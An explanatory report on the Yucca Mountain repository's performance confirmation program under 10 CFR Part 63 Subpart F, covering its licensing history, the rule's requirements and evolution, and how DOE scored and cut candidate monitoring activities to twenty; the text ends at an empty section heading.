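# Performance confirmation at Yucca Mountain: testing a repository's safety case before closure under 10 CFR Part 63, Subpart F

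## The Yucca Mountain repository and its licensing steps

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The US Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury the country's spent nuclear fuel and high-level radioactive waste there. Spent fuel has already been used in a reactor. High-level waste is mostly the residue from reprocessing spent fuel, which the United States did mainly for weapons. Both stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and a deep repository is meant to keep them away from people without anyone having to look after them.

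DOE would have built and run the repository under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. The NRC wrote regulations for this one site, Part 63 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 63). Subpart F requires DOE to run a performance confirmation program of tests, monitoring and analysis to check whether the information used to license the repository is still sound. The program starts while DOE is still investigating the site and ends when DOE seals the tunnels.

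### The site and the design

The design DOE submitted in 2008 put the waste in long parallel tunnels (emplacement drifts), each about 5.5 meters across. The drifts would lie roughly 300 meters below the surface and about 300 meters above the water table, the level below which water fills every pore and crack. The rock there, in what geologists call the unsaturated zone, is damp but not flooded. This placement is unusual, since the Swedish, Finnish and French repository designs all put the waste below the water table.

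DOE expected to place roughly 11,000 sealed waste packages in the drifts. Each would have an inner vessel of stainless steel and an outer shell of Alloy 22, a nickel alloy that resists corrosion. DOE would then cover the packages with titanium drip shields, meant to keep off dripping water and falling rock. It would install the shields only shortly before closure, so the packages would be uncovered for nearly all the time that people could still enter the drifts.

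Most of the design addresses water, the main route by which waste could get out. Water can corrode a package, dissolve the radionuclides (radioactive isotopes) inside and carry them down to the aquifer that supplies wells in Amargosa Valley, to the south. DOE credited three barriers with preventing or slowing this. The upper natural barrier is the ground surface and the rock above the drifts. Little rain falls there, evaporation and plants return most of it to the air, and water moving through unsaturated rock tends to flow around an opening instead of dripping into it as seepage. The engineered barrier consists of the drifts, the shields, the packages and the waste itself. The lower natural barrier includes the rock under the drifts and the aquifer beyond, where many radionuclides stick to minerals and travel far more slowly than the water does.

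Part 63 requires the repository to have both natural barriers and an engineered barrier system (*Performance objectives for the geologic repository after permanent closure*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations). The rule sets no minimum performance for any single barrier. The NRC's older, general repository rule did set minimums for separate parts of a repository, such as how long groundwater must take to travel. In 1995 a National Academy of Sciences committee advised against such subsystem requirements for Yucca Mountain, and the NRC left them out of Part 63, according to the NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*. DOE must instead meet a limit on the radiation dose from the repository as a whole. An instrument reading in a drift can therefore usually be compared only with the value DOE's models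 predicted, not with a legal limit.

### Performance assessment and the dose limits

DOE had to show compliance by performance assessment, a computer analysis that estimates the radiation doses people could receive after closure. DOE first lists the features, events and processes that might affect the repository, such as faults, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and the slow corrosion of metal. For the first 10,000 years, it must leave out anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring, or about one chance in 10,000 over the whole period. It then builds linked models of what remains, covering how much rain enters the mountain, how much of it seeps into the drifts, how fast the packages corrode, how quickly radionuclides dissolve, and how they move through the rock to a well.

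Many inputs to these models are uncertain, so DOE runs the linked models many times, each time drawing a different set of values from the plausible ranges. Each run produces a curve of dose against time. Rare events count in proportion to their probability. Under the eCFR's *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards*, compliance depends on the arithmetic mean of the projected doses. A few runs with very large doses can raise this mean even when most runs show almost no dose.

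The mean dose must stay within 0.15 millisievert (15 millirem) a year for 10,000 years after disposal, and within 1.0 millisievert (100 millirem) a year from then until one million years. For comparison, an average American receives about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The limits apply to a hypothetical adult, the "reasonably maximally exposed individual", who lives above the most contaminated part of the groundwater, eats and lives like the present residents of Amargosa Valley, and drinks two liters of well water a day. DOE must also meet both limits in a scenario where someone drilling for water bores through a degraded waste package. A separate set of limits protects groundwater for the first 10,000 years.

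The two-stage limit resulted from a lawsuit. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the radiation standards that the NRC applies, limited doses for only 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended assessing the repository at the time of greatest risk within the period when the geology is predictable, on the order of a million years at Yucca Mountain. In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cutoff as inconsistent with that advice. The EPA issued the final long-term limit in October 2008, some months after DOE filed its application, and the NRC wrote it into Part 63 in March 2009.

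The NRC also set some of the inputs by regulation. DOE must assume that society, human biology and technology remain as they were when it applied for a license. For the period after 10,000 years, it may represent climate change by a constant rate of water percolating to the repository, drawn from a distribution that has a mean of 41 millimeters a year and runs from 10 to 100. Measurements in the mountain could not change these figures unless the NRC amended its rule.

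No test can cover the first 10,000 years, let alone the full million. DOE planned on about a century of access to the drifts and expected the packages to stay intact throughout, so even perfect monitoring would reveal very little about dose. Finding no release would be equally consistent with a sound model and a badly wrong one. Part 63 allows for this by requiring DOE to establish a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, a standard that requires less than absolute proof because such proof "is impossible to attain" for disposal.

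Tests can, however, check the models' inputs. A team can measure whether water drips into a heated drift, or how fast a sample of Alloy 22 loses metal, and compare the result with the value in the model. The eCFR's *Licenses* (Subpart B of Part 63) requires DOE to support its models with a suitable mix of field tests, tests in the mountain itself, laboratory tests, monitoring data and studies of natural analogs, which are places where a similar process has occurred naturally for a very long time. Performance confirmation continues this checking after DOE submits its application.

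### The order of approvals

DOE must investigate the site, a stage called site characterization, before it applies for a license. During this stage, it reports to the NRC at least every six months, and NRC staff may visit the site and watch the tests. DOE then submits an application containing its performance assessment, its design and a description of its performance confirmation program. The NRC therefore reviews the safety case and the plan for checking it together.

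The NRC's first approval is the construction authorization. To grant it, the Commission, the NRC's governing body, must find reasonable assurance that the facility can receive and handle the waste without unreasonable risk to the public, and a reasonable expectation that the waste can stay there permanently without such risk. DOE may then build the repository but may not yet bring in waste. The authorization also requires DOE to tell the NRC about any site data from construction that fall outside the predicted limits used in the design, and about deficiencies that could later harm safety if left uncorrected.

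DOE next needs a license to receive and possess waste. It must first update its application with what it learned during excavation, including the results of research into whether its designs, models and parameter values were adequate. Excavation exposes far more rock than boreholes do, and the update lets the NRC weigh that evidence before any waste arrives. According to FindLaw's *Standards for issuance of a license*, the Commission must find, among other things, that the license will not pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety.

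The last approval is for permanent closure, which requires a license amendment, according to FindLaw's *Particular activities requiring license amendment*. DOE's application for the amendment must update the performance assessment with data from performance confirmation. Until closure, DOE must be able to retrieve the waste. Closure means sealing the shafts, ramps and boreholes, and according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) it "represents the end of the performance confirmation program".

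DOE based its plans on a period of 100 years before closure, during which it would load the drifts and then keep ventilating them to remove heat from the waste. The conditions that matter most to the safety case, hot and unventilated drifts with drip shields in place, would begin only at closure, when the testing ended. DOE therefore planned a test drift that would imitate those conditions earlier.

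### From application to suspension

Congress chose the site well before the science was complete. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made disposal a federal responsibility and required DOE to start taking spent fuel from utilities by January 31, 1998. In 1987 Congress directed DOE to study only Yucca Mountain, and in 2002 it designated the mountain as the repository site over Nevada's objection. DOE submitted its license application on June 3, 2008 (NRC, *Key Documents*), and the NRC accepted it for review that September.

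The Obama administration then abandoned the project. In March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw the application "with prejudice", which would have barred it from filing again, and on September 30 it shut the office that had run the repository program. According to background text for a House subcommittee hearing, posted in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), the reasons were policy rather than technical, so no monitoring result had led to the request.

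The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC's panel of judges for contested licensing cases, refused to let DOE withdraw its license application. On appeal, the Commission split two to two in September 2011, with the fifth commissioner recused. The Commission told the board to finish its case management because money was short, and the board suspended the proceeding on September 30, 2011.

Washington and South Carolina, which store large amounts of defense waste, sued along with private parties. In August 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ordered the NRC to resume the licensing process by issuing a writ of mandamus, which compels an agency to carry out a legal duty. That November the Commission directed its staff to finish their Safety Evaluation Report, the technical review of the application. The staff had published the first of five volumes in 2010 and issued the other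 four between October 2014 and January 2015.

The NRC staff concluded that the application met Part 63 with two exceptions, because DOE did not own the land or hold the water rights it needed to build and operate the repository. For that reason, according to the NRC staff's summary, they did not recommend a construction authorization. The hearing text on Hill Heat omits both exceptions and reports only that the application met the requirements. The staff accepted the performance confirmation program in Volume 4 of its *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014).

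Several steps remained after the staff review before the Commission could make a decision. The NRC completed one in May 2016, a groundwater supplement to DOE's environmental impact statement. The hearing has never taken place, and DOE and the NRC would still have to resolve about 300 contentions, the formal objections that Nevada and other parties have filed. DOE has done nothing to restart the process, and Congress has not funded it.

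### Where the project stands

Federal law still designates only Yucca Mountain for the permanent disposal of this waste, but federal policy has moved away from the site. In January 2026, DOE invited states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine fuel manufacture, enrichment and reprocessing with final disposal. On July 28, after reviewing 28 applications from 26 states, DOE's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as potential hosts. DOE did not immediately reply when reporters asked what this meant for Nevada, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*.

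A week later Nevada's two senators, Jacky Rosen and Catherine Cortez Masto, moved to make the change permanent. Their Jobs, Not Waste Act would prohibit any current or future designation of Yucca Mountain as a repository. They had introduced a version of the bill in the previous Congress. Portuondo (2026) noted in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* on August 4 that the bill matched the administration's push for willing host states.

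West Virginia joined the candidates in September, but its governor withdrew it after local opposition, as Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* describes. On December 1, 2026, DOE announced it was drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. Idaho's governor's office insisted its talks were continuing, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). None of these agreements is final, and Congress would have to approve a new disposal site before any of them could replace Yucca Mountain, as KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026) points out.

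DOE dug exploratory tunnels at Yucca Mountain and ran tests in them for years, but it never built an emplacement drift or received a waste package. The performance confirmation program never went beyond the measurements that DOE began during site characterization. The later work, including tests during construction and a heated drift containing real waste, was planned but never carried out.

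## What the rule means by performance confirmation

DOE carried out little of the program, so its meaning has to come mainly from the text of Part 63. Section 63.2, in the eCFR's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository* (2001), defines performance confirmation as a program of "tests, experiments, and analyses" conducted "to evaluate the adequacy of the information used to demonstrate compliance" with the repository's performance objectives. That information consists of the measurements, assumptions and models behind DOE's license application.

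Before closure, the performance objectives require DOE to limit radiation exposure to workers and the public and to keep the waste retrievable. After closure, they require it to meet the dose and groundwater limits. Performance confirmation therefore covers the assumption that the drifts will stay open long enough for crews to remove waste, as well as assumptions about corrosion.

Section 63.102(m), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Concepts* (2014), gives a fuller description. The program evaluates the assumptions, data and analyses behind the NRC findings that let DOE build the repository and then put waste in it. DOE monitors key "geotechnical and design parameters", meaning measurable properties of the rock and the engineered parts. It looks for significant changes from the conditions in the application that may affect compliance with the limits on individual dose and groundwater contamination.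 This description mentions only objectives for the period after closure, so it is narrower than the definition in section 63.2. The definition prevails wherever the two conflict because section 63.102 is only an overview.

Other parts of the rule require DOE to carry out the program. The NRC's *Tests* (section 63.74) includes it among the tests that DOE must perform. DOE must also design the repository to accommodate the program, which means planning for instruments, access and test areas before crews excavate the drifts. As with the rest of Part 63, the Commission may grant an exemption that is lawful, endangers no one and serves the public interest.

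### Two questions about the repository

The eCFR's *Performance Confirmation Program* gives the full text of Subpart F's four sections, 63.131 to 63.134. The general requirements are in 63.131. Paragraph (a) requires the program to provide data on two questions, and an activity that addresses neither does not belong in the program.

One question is whether the conditions DOE finds underground, and the changes it causes there, are within the limits assumed in the licensing review. A crew excavating a new drift might find more open fractures than the boreholes had suggested. Later, heat from the waste might drive water out of the rock around the drift. A surprising measurement can still fall inside the range of values that the NRC accepted when it reviewed the application.

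The other question is whether the repository's natural and engineered parts are "functioning as intended and anticipated". It applies to parts "designed or assumed" to act as barriers after closure. DOE designs the waste packages, but it can only assume that the rock below them will hold back radionuclides.

This second question is much harder to answer because the barriers function mainly after closure. A drip shield in storage diverts no water, and a package in a dry, ventilated drift is exposed to little of the water that could corrode it. DOE can instead test the processes that affect a barrier's performance, such as corrosion. The results support the barrier model only indirectly, because they do not show the barrier itself functioning.

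In July 2003 the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste, which advised the NRC, held a workshop on DOE's plans. The keynote speaker, the consultant Chris Whipple, questioned how far DOE needed to confirm conditions that do not affect compliance, according to the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste Working Group*. He also disliked the word "confirmation" because he thought it could convey overconfidence or suggest that any departure from a prediction was a failure. The definition in Part 63 avoids the second problem, since information can be adequate without being exactly right. A corrosion rate somewhat higher than predicted would matter only if it weakened the case for compliance.

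### What each section requires

The remaining paragraphs of 63.131 require DOE to run the program from site characterization until permanent closure. The program must include monitoring and experiments in the mountain, as well as laboratory and field tests, "as may be appropriate" to answer the two questions. It must not reduce the repository's ability to meet its objectives. A borehole drilled to measure moisture could open a new path for water to reach the waste.

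DOE must also establish a baseline for the natural conditions that its own work may change, then monitor and analyze departures from it. The program starts early because tunneling and ventilation dry the surrounding rock, after which nobody can measure the undisturbed moisture content at the same spot.

Section 63.132 covers the rock and the design during construction and operation. DOE must run a continuing program of surveillance, measurement, testing and geologic mapping, and must evaluate underground conditions against its design assumptions. DOE chooses the parameters to measure and names them in its performance confirmation plan. They must include interactions between natural and engineered parts, such as a change in the chemistry of water that runs over steel rock supports. DOE must compare the results with the original design bases and assumptions and report significant differences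 to the Commission.

The same section requires DOE to monitor the "thermomechanical response" of the underground facility, meaning how the rock and openings move and deform as they heat up. DOE must do this inside the mountain until permanent closure. The requirement has no qualifiers, which makes it one of the firmest in Subpart F.

Section 63.133 requires DOE to test engineered components, including seals for boreholes and shafts, drip shields, and backfill (material packed into the tunnels). DOE must also test how heat from the waste packages affects the shields, the rock and the water. It must do this testing during the early stages of construction, beginning "as early as practicable". Since DOE may not bring in waste for disposal until it has a license, the heat tests at that stage would in practice have to use heaters instead of waste.

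Two of these tests have deadlines. If the design includes backfill, DOE must test how well it can place and compact the material before permanent backfilling begins. It must also test the seals for boreholes, shafts and ramps before full-scale sealing begins. Testing first can reveal that a method fails before DOE uses it throughout the repository.

Section 63.134 requires a program at the repository to monitor the condition of the waste packages. The monitored packages must be representative of those in the drifts, and their surroundings must be too, as far as safe operation allows. DOE could not, for example, test a loaded package by pouring corrosive water over it. The program must include laboratory experiments that focus on the inside of the packages, which is hard to monitor with instruments in a drift. The experiments must duplicate the conditions of the emplaced packages "to the extent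 practical", and the monitoring must continue "as long as practical" up to closure.

### How much the qualifiers excuse

"Where practicable" in 63.131(a) is the broadest of these qualifiers because it applies to both of the program's basic questions. Part 63 does not define it. On a plain reading, it excuses DOE from producing an answer it has no workable way to get, but DOE must still have a program, compare its measurements with its design assumptions, and report the differences.

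There is a good case for the qualifier, because without it DOE would have to show before closure that every barrier was working, including barriers that only start to function after closure. Whipple's list of traps for a monitoring program began with agreeing to do things that cannot be done. It also included claiming safety based on monitoring that was too short or too limited in extent.

Direct measurement is least practicable for the barriers whose long-term behavior is least certain, and DOE makes the first judgment about what is practicable. The main safeguard is the NRC's review of the plan in the license application, during which the NRC can challenge that judgment. Once the NRC has accepted a plan that includes a particular measurement, DOE would find it harder to argue that the measurement was never practicable.

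"As long as practical" applies only to monitoring the waste packages; thermomechanical monitoring must continue until closure. Heat and radiation would keep people out of loaded drifts, instruments would fail, and the drip shields would eventually cover the packages. DOE could therefore stop monitoring the packages before closure while the rest of the program continued, which could leave a gap in the evidence about the main engineered barrier during the last years before the NRC decides whether to allow closure.

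### Other kinds of testing

Part 63 requires several other programs that use similar instruments and sometimes the same staff, but DOE carries them out at different times and for different reasons.

| Program | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site characterization | Before the license application | Establish the geologic conditions and the range of each parameter |
| Research on safety questions | On a schedule that DOE sets out in its application | Resolve doubts about whether a design or barrier is adequate |
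| Performance confirmation | From site characterization until closure | Check the information behind the licensing decisions |
| Routine surveillance | During operations | Keep equipment and structures in working order |
| Monitoring after closure | After the repository is sealed | Watch the closed site |

Site characterization and performance confirmation overlap in time, which has caused suspicion. Under the NRC's draft plan for reviewing the application, staff would look for any "additional site characterization work" that DOE still needed to do. Some commenters asked why the NRC would accept an application before DOE had finished studying the site, and objected to moving unfinished work into performance confirmation or into research on safety questions.

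The NRC replied in its *Yucca Mountain Review Plan, NUREG-1804, Revision 2, Final Report* (2003) that it could not grant a license unless DOE had shown that it met the requirements, but that knowledge of the site would keep growing as performance confirmation continued. That answers the legal objection, though the staff must still judge in each case whether a gap is serious enough to block approval. At the workshop a few days earlier, Whipple had similarly argued that performance confirmation should not be used to put off awkward technical issues, and that nobody could reasonably propose waiting until 2050 because the science would be better by then.

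Performance confirmation is harder to distinguish from research on safety questions, partly because the rule uses similar words for both. Section 63.21 requires DOE to identify the parts of the repository that need research "to confirm the adequacy of design" and to give a schedule for resolving the open questions. In practice, research addresses questions that DOE's application leaves open, while performance confirmation checks answers the application already relies on.

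In the 1990s, a laboratory began soaking samples of Alloy 22 in hot salt solutions and weighing them every few years. The experiment was initially part of DOE's research and development on waste packages. It was not strictly site characterization, because Part 63 defines that in terms of geologic conditions. Its early results supplied a corrosion rate for the license application.

If the laboratory keeps the same samples in the same tanks after licensing and compares their weight loss with that rate, the experiment becomes performance confirmation because its purpose has changed. It can qualify even though it began before licensing, because the rule requires the program to begin early. The experiment would count as research, however, if the application had left open whether the alloy could suffer some other form of attack, such as deep pitting, and DOE was using the samples to find out.

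When the NRC issued Part 63, it defended laboratory experiments on package materials as appropriate because DOE's assumptions about the materials' long-term performance relied on short-term data. Extending an old experiment provides the longer record that was missing.

During construction, 63.132 makes geologic mapping in newly excavated drifts part of performance confirmation, because the geologists then have accepted values to compare with what they see. They would use the same methods and record the same features as they did in the exploratory tunnels during site characterization.

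An air sampler in the repository's exhaust could serve both operational safety and performance confirmation. It would help DOE meet its duty to control and monitor radioactive releases during operations, which protects workers and the public. It could also reveal a leaking waste package, which would be evidence about a barrier. Whipple thought that monitoring the ventilation air would detect early failures more directly and reliably than sampling groundwater. Checking the ventilation fan's bearings would normally be only routine surveillance, because it tests equipment and not an assumption in the safety case.

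DOE's contractor had to make similar judgments when it drew up the program. By the 2003 workshop, it had removed 26 of 99 candidate activities because they fit better in other testing programs.

### From Part 60 to Part 63

The NRC first wrote a Subpart F in June 1983, for its general repository rule, Part 60. *Performance Confirmation Program* (1983) contains the same two questions, the same "where practicable" qualifier, and the same start and end points. The NRC carried most of this text into Part 63 in 2001 but made several changes that affect the meaning.

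Under Part 60, the program evaluates the "accuracy and adequacy" of the information used to show that the repository will meet its objectives after closure, according to USLegal's *Performance Confirmation [Energy] Law and Legal Definition*. Part 63 made the definition looser by referring only to adequacy, and broader by dropping the restriction to the period after closure.

In its comments on the proposed rule, DOE argued that performance confirmation should concentrate on verifying the performance assessment, so that DOE and the NRC could focus on whatever contributed most to the dose estimates and their uncertainty. In *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001), the NRC agreed that the period after closure was the main focus. But it rejected the narrower scope because it also had to make findings about operations, and DOE needed data to confirm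 that it could retrieve the waste. The NRC then revised the definition to make the wider scope clear.

The second question covers components that serve either repository operation or performance after closure, although a strict reading of Part 63 would limit it to components that do both. Part 60 covers components that repository operation requires "or" that DOE designed or assumed would act as barriers after closure, and Part 63 replaces that "or" with "and". The strict reading would leave out the drip shields, which play no part in operations. The NRC ruled out that reading when it explained that the requirements cover performance both before and after closure. Section 63.133 also lists drip shields among the components for testing.

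Section 63.131 also omits Part 60's requirement for an established plan to analyze the data, feed the results back and take "appropriate action". The NRC does not explain the omission in its replies on performance confirmation. Section 63.132 partly fills this gap by requiring DOE to report significant differences and recommend changes, but only Part 60 requires an action plan in advance. Part 60 still applies to repositories elsewhere, so this requirement could apply if Congress approved a different site.

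The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the NRC to delete sections 63.132 to 63.134, arguing that they were unnecessary and took away flexibility that 63.131 had given. The NRC conceded that the sections were too prescriptive and loosened them, but it kept them, mainly because Part 63 set no minimum standards for individual barriers. Some commenters thought Part 63 relied too heavily on a single computer assessment of the whole repository, and the NRC replied that an effective performance confirmation program would partly address this concern.

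Confirmation tests can only partly replace minimum standards for barriers, because they check whether a barrier performs as DOE assumed without setting how well it must perform. If DOE assumed very little of a barrier, a weak result could still match the assumption. The tests are most useful where the safety case depends heavily on a barrier, because a poor result would undermine the case.

The proposed 63.132 listed the minimum measurements DOE must make. DOE called the list too prescriptive, and the NRC removed it because the design was still changing and some of the measurements might not remain justified. Instead, DOE would propose the parameters to measure and the NRC would review them. At DOE's suggestion, the NRC also allowed design tests outside the mountain and required the backfill test only if the design included backfill.

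Another commenter feared that the waste package section, which stated no objectives or criteria, could lead to a very large and expensive program of full-scale tests. The NRC answered that DOE was responsible for working out the details and keeping the program focused. This gives DOE considerable influence over which of its own assumptions are tested. The NRC accepted that rather than fix test methods in a regulation years before construction.

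At the EPA's request, the NRC added a requirement that the closure update draw on performance confirmation data. Without this requirement, DOE could in principle have collected decades of measurements and then applied to close the repository based only on its original analysis.

### Why the program ends at closure

The 1983 rule ended performance confirmation at permanent closure, and Part 63 kept that provision almost word for word. In its 2001 replies on performance confirmation, the NRC did not discuss extending the program past closure or explain why it stops there, so the reason has to be inferred from the rest of the rule.

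The program seems to exist to inform the NRC's decision on whether DOE may seal the repository. DOE must be able to retrieve the waste until it has completed the program and the NRC has reviewed the results. In 1983 the NRC reasoned that 50 years of emplacement and performance confirmation would probably resolve the significant technical uncertainties. On that view, the NRC would have enough evidence by closure to stop testing. Later measurements would also have less practical use, because removing waste would be far harder once the shafts and ramps were sealed.

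There are also physical and institutional reasons not to base the safety case on long-term monitoring. Power and data cables running through a seal could weaken it, and the rule forbids testing that harms the repository's performance. The NRC also considered it impossible to make scientifically sound forecasts of how long institutional controls would remain reliable. A safety case that relied on people reading instruments for thousands of years would need such a forecast.

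These arguments are strongest against monitoring for thousands of years and weaker against monitoring for a few more decades, when DOE would still exist and the drifts would for the first time be hot, unventilated and fitted with drip shields. Part 63 leaves room for such work, because DOE's application to close the repository must describe a post-closure monitoring program. That program is separate from Subpart F, whose requirements for baselines, representative packages and comparison with design assumptions do not apply to it.

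### Recent changes to NRC rules

Subpart F was still in force on August 5, 2026, with the two questions and all the qualifiers unchanged. The NRC has been rewriting many of its other regulations under two executive orders from 2025, and one of the resulting rules affects Part 63.

In December 2025 the NRC (2025) added expiry dates to regulations that it considered outdated, duplicative or seldom used. The order behind this rule exempted permitting systems that Congress had authorized, which the NRC took to include its standards for license applicants. The NRC still added expiry dates to some licensing provisions because nobody was using them. It did not add one to Subpart F, although no repository has ever operated under it.

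It did include section 63.5, which says that only a written interpretation by the NRC's General Counsel, or one the Commission has specifically authorized, can bind the Commission on the meaning of Part 63. That section will expire on January 8, 2027, unless the NRC extends it. The NRC explained that people had rarely relied on such provisions and that it doubted whether the General Counsel could bind the Commission on a question of law. The expiry would not change DOE's duties, but it would remove one formal way to settle what a phrase like "where practicable" means.

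Other recent NRC actions do not change the performance confirmation requirements. In February 2026 the NRC dropped a 2007 proposal on security at a repository licensed under Part 63, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). In June the NRC (2026) proposed new rules for land disposal of low-level waste, including the more radioactive Greater-Than-Class-C waste. Its proposed overhaul of reactor licensing, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend eight parts of the agency's regulations, but not Part 63. That document also describes a review of all NRC regulations, so a later proposal could still change Subpart F.

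## How DOE chose twenty activities from over 300 candidates

The NRC dropped its proposed list of minimum measurements from Subpart F, so DOE had to write its own. The twenty activities in the license application are those left after a scoring exercise that began in 2002 and several later rounds of cuts. DOE's main contractor, Bechtel SAIC, did the work, and its *Performance Confirmation Plan* (2004) is its fullest account of the result.

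### The plans before 2002

DOE issued its first plan in September 1997 to support the Viability Assessment, a review of whether the site still looked workable. DOE replaced the plan in March 2000, while preparing to recommend the site to the president.

The 2000 version started from "principal factors", the processes that most affected the dose in DOE's performance assessments. According to the Yucca Mountain Project's *Performance Confirmation Plan*, a factor had to be important to safety, measurable, predictable, and subject to change from construction, waste emplacement or the passage of time. DOE added other tests where a regulation required them or a model needed validation.

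This approach fit the final 2001 version of Part 63 poorly, because the rule requires DOE to identify the repository's barriers and describe what each can do. A barrier may have little effect on the calculated dose as long as the other barriers work, so a list of principal factors could easily omit it. In July 2003 the contractor completed a new plan organized around nine barriers, four natural and five engineered. The contractor chose the activities by multi-attribute utility analysis, a method for comparing options against several goals.

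### How the scoring worked

The contractor defined an "activity" as a parameter paired with a way of measuring it. To learn the temperature and humidity around the waste packages, for example, DOE could put instruments in the drift air or send a remotely operated vehicle to the package surface. These counted as two activities because they differed in accuracy and cost.

On August 26, 2002, about 25 managers and scientists met for a day to agree on what made an activity worthwhile, according to LeCain, Snell and colleagues (2006), in *Development of the Performance Confirmation Program at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, an account by people who worked on the program. They settled on three criteria:

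- **Sensitivity:** how much the performance of a barrier, or of the whole repository, depends on the parameter.
- **Confidence:** how sure the project was of the value or model it already used. Low confidence raised the score.
- **Accuracy:** how well the proposed method would measure the parameter, including its variation from place to place and over time.

In September, groups of specialists listed the parameters in their own fields and ways to measure them. They came up with 237 parameters and 360 activities, according to the NRC's proceedings of the 2003 workshop. They then scored the activities with a detailed questionnaire, which was meant to make a hydrologist and a metallurgist apply the criteria in the same way. For spatial coverage, for instance, they chose among five levels, from a measurement at a single, possibly unrepresentative spot to one at every relevant location.

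A small core team scored the activities separately as a check. If the two scores differed by more than 10 percent of the gap between the best and worst activities, the scorers discussed the difference until it was small. A senior manager settled the few remaining cases. After merging overlapping entries, the project had 204 parameters and 287 activities.

Managers of the performance assessment, not the specialists, set the weight of each criterion by answering questions about trade-offs. Eight participants gave a weight to each of the five levels of spatial coverage, and the contractor used the average. Managers also weighted the nine barriers, drawing partly on earlier risk studies.

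The contractor combined these judgments into a single number, the activity's utility. It estimated what perfect information about a parameter would be worth, then scaled that value down according to the accuracy of the method. In an invented example, perfect knowledge of a corrosion rate is worth 60 points and perfect knowledge of the rock's moisture is worth 40. If the corrosion test is 50 percent accurate and the moisture test 90 percent accurate, their utilities are 30 and 36, so the moisture test ranks higher even though moisture matters less.

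### One ranking worked through

Karen Jenni, who presented the analysis at the workshop, illustrated it with two of the candidates. One was a set of hydraulic tests to find out how water moves through fault zones below the water table. The other was a set of tests to see how the material of the invert, the floor of an emplacement drift, absorbs and conducts water.

| | Fault-zone tests | Invert tests |
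|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the barrier to the parameter | High | Moderate |
| Confidence in the current range | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Change over time | Not expected | Expected, but the tests would miss it |
| Confidence that the tests capture spatial variation | High | Low |
| Estimated operating cost | $750,000 | $300,000 |
| Utility | 51.0 (see below) | 1.7 |

The fault-zone utility appears as 510 in the NRC's scanned proceedings, but it is probably 51.0 with a lost decimal point, since the other score has one decimal place. At 51.0, the fault-zone tests provide 6.8 points of utility per $100,000 and the invert tests about 0.6, a ratio of roughly twelve to one. At 510, the ratio would be about 120 to one, and the fault-zone tests would still rank higher.

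The project was equally confident about both parameters, so the gap came from the other criteria and from the weights on the two barriers. The contractor kept the fault-zone tests and later expanded them to cover how dissolved substances travel as well as how water flows. It left out the invert tests, which would have strengthened the evidence on one requirement of the rule, because managers judged that the rest of the program already covered that requirement.

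### From scores to twenty activities

Ranking activities by utility was not enough to choose a program. Some activities cost less when done together because they share a tunnel or a vehicle, and Subpart F requires some tests regardless of their score. The contractor therefore assembled eleven "portfolios", each a complete set of activities that could serve as the program.

Portfolio A was the cheapest set that addressed every requirement, and portfolio K included every activity with a positive benefit, regardless of cost. Portfolios C, D and E each included the activities above a certain ratio of utility to cost. F and G were designed to test hypotheses, such as a claim that no more than a stated percentage of rain and snow would soak into the mountain. Other portfolios favored a particular location or type of test. The contractor compared six of the eleven in detail on utility, cost and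 how well they covered each paragraph of Subpart F.

Managers chose C, which had 99 activities and captured 82 percent of the total utility. They then went through the activities one at a time, moving 26 to other testing programs, combining three with others, changing the scope of three and adding two, which left about 70.

Managers dropped further modeling and experiments on how magma would damage a waste package because the performance assessment already assumed that magma would destroy any package it hit. Testing could only have made its estimate less pessimistic.

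Bechtel SAIC later described cost as a minor consideration in developing the plan, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of a portfolio defined by utility per dollar. Reviewers considered cost again in the next round of cuts, which began in the fall of 2003. They asked whether each activity's benefit justified its cost, whether another activity already met its objective, and whether it was really a technical specification or an improvement to a model. They removed activities that did little to support compliance or the assessment of repository performance, and added a few to cover the rule more fully.

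They also merged related activities, so DOE gave up less testing than the drop from over 300 to twenty suggests. In 2003, the program had nine activities on the details of waste package and drip shield corrosion. The 2004 plan covers much of the same work under one heading, corrosion testing. Of the twenty activities, eleven address Subpart F's general requirements, four address the rock and the design, one covers seals and backfill, and four cover the waste packages and the waste inside them.

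DOE cut more activities on volcanism than on most other subjects. James Blink, who described the proposed program at the 2003 workshop, identified volcanism as the largest single contributor to the calculated dose, even after weighting for its low probability. The program then included about 13 activities on volcanism, such as drilling into magnetic anomalies that might be buried volcanoes and asking experts for a new estimate of the chance of an eruption.

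Volcanic activity ranked highest on risk, but the program that DOE described as risk-informed mostly left it out. None of the final twenty activities measures it, and the drilling went to a separate category of optional tests, outside Subpart F and its reporting duties. DOE could reasonably argue that counting old volcanoes improves a model rather than confirming a prediction.

### Revisions from 2004 to 2008

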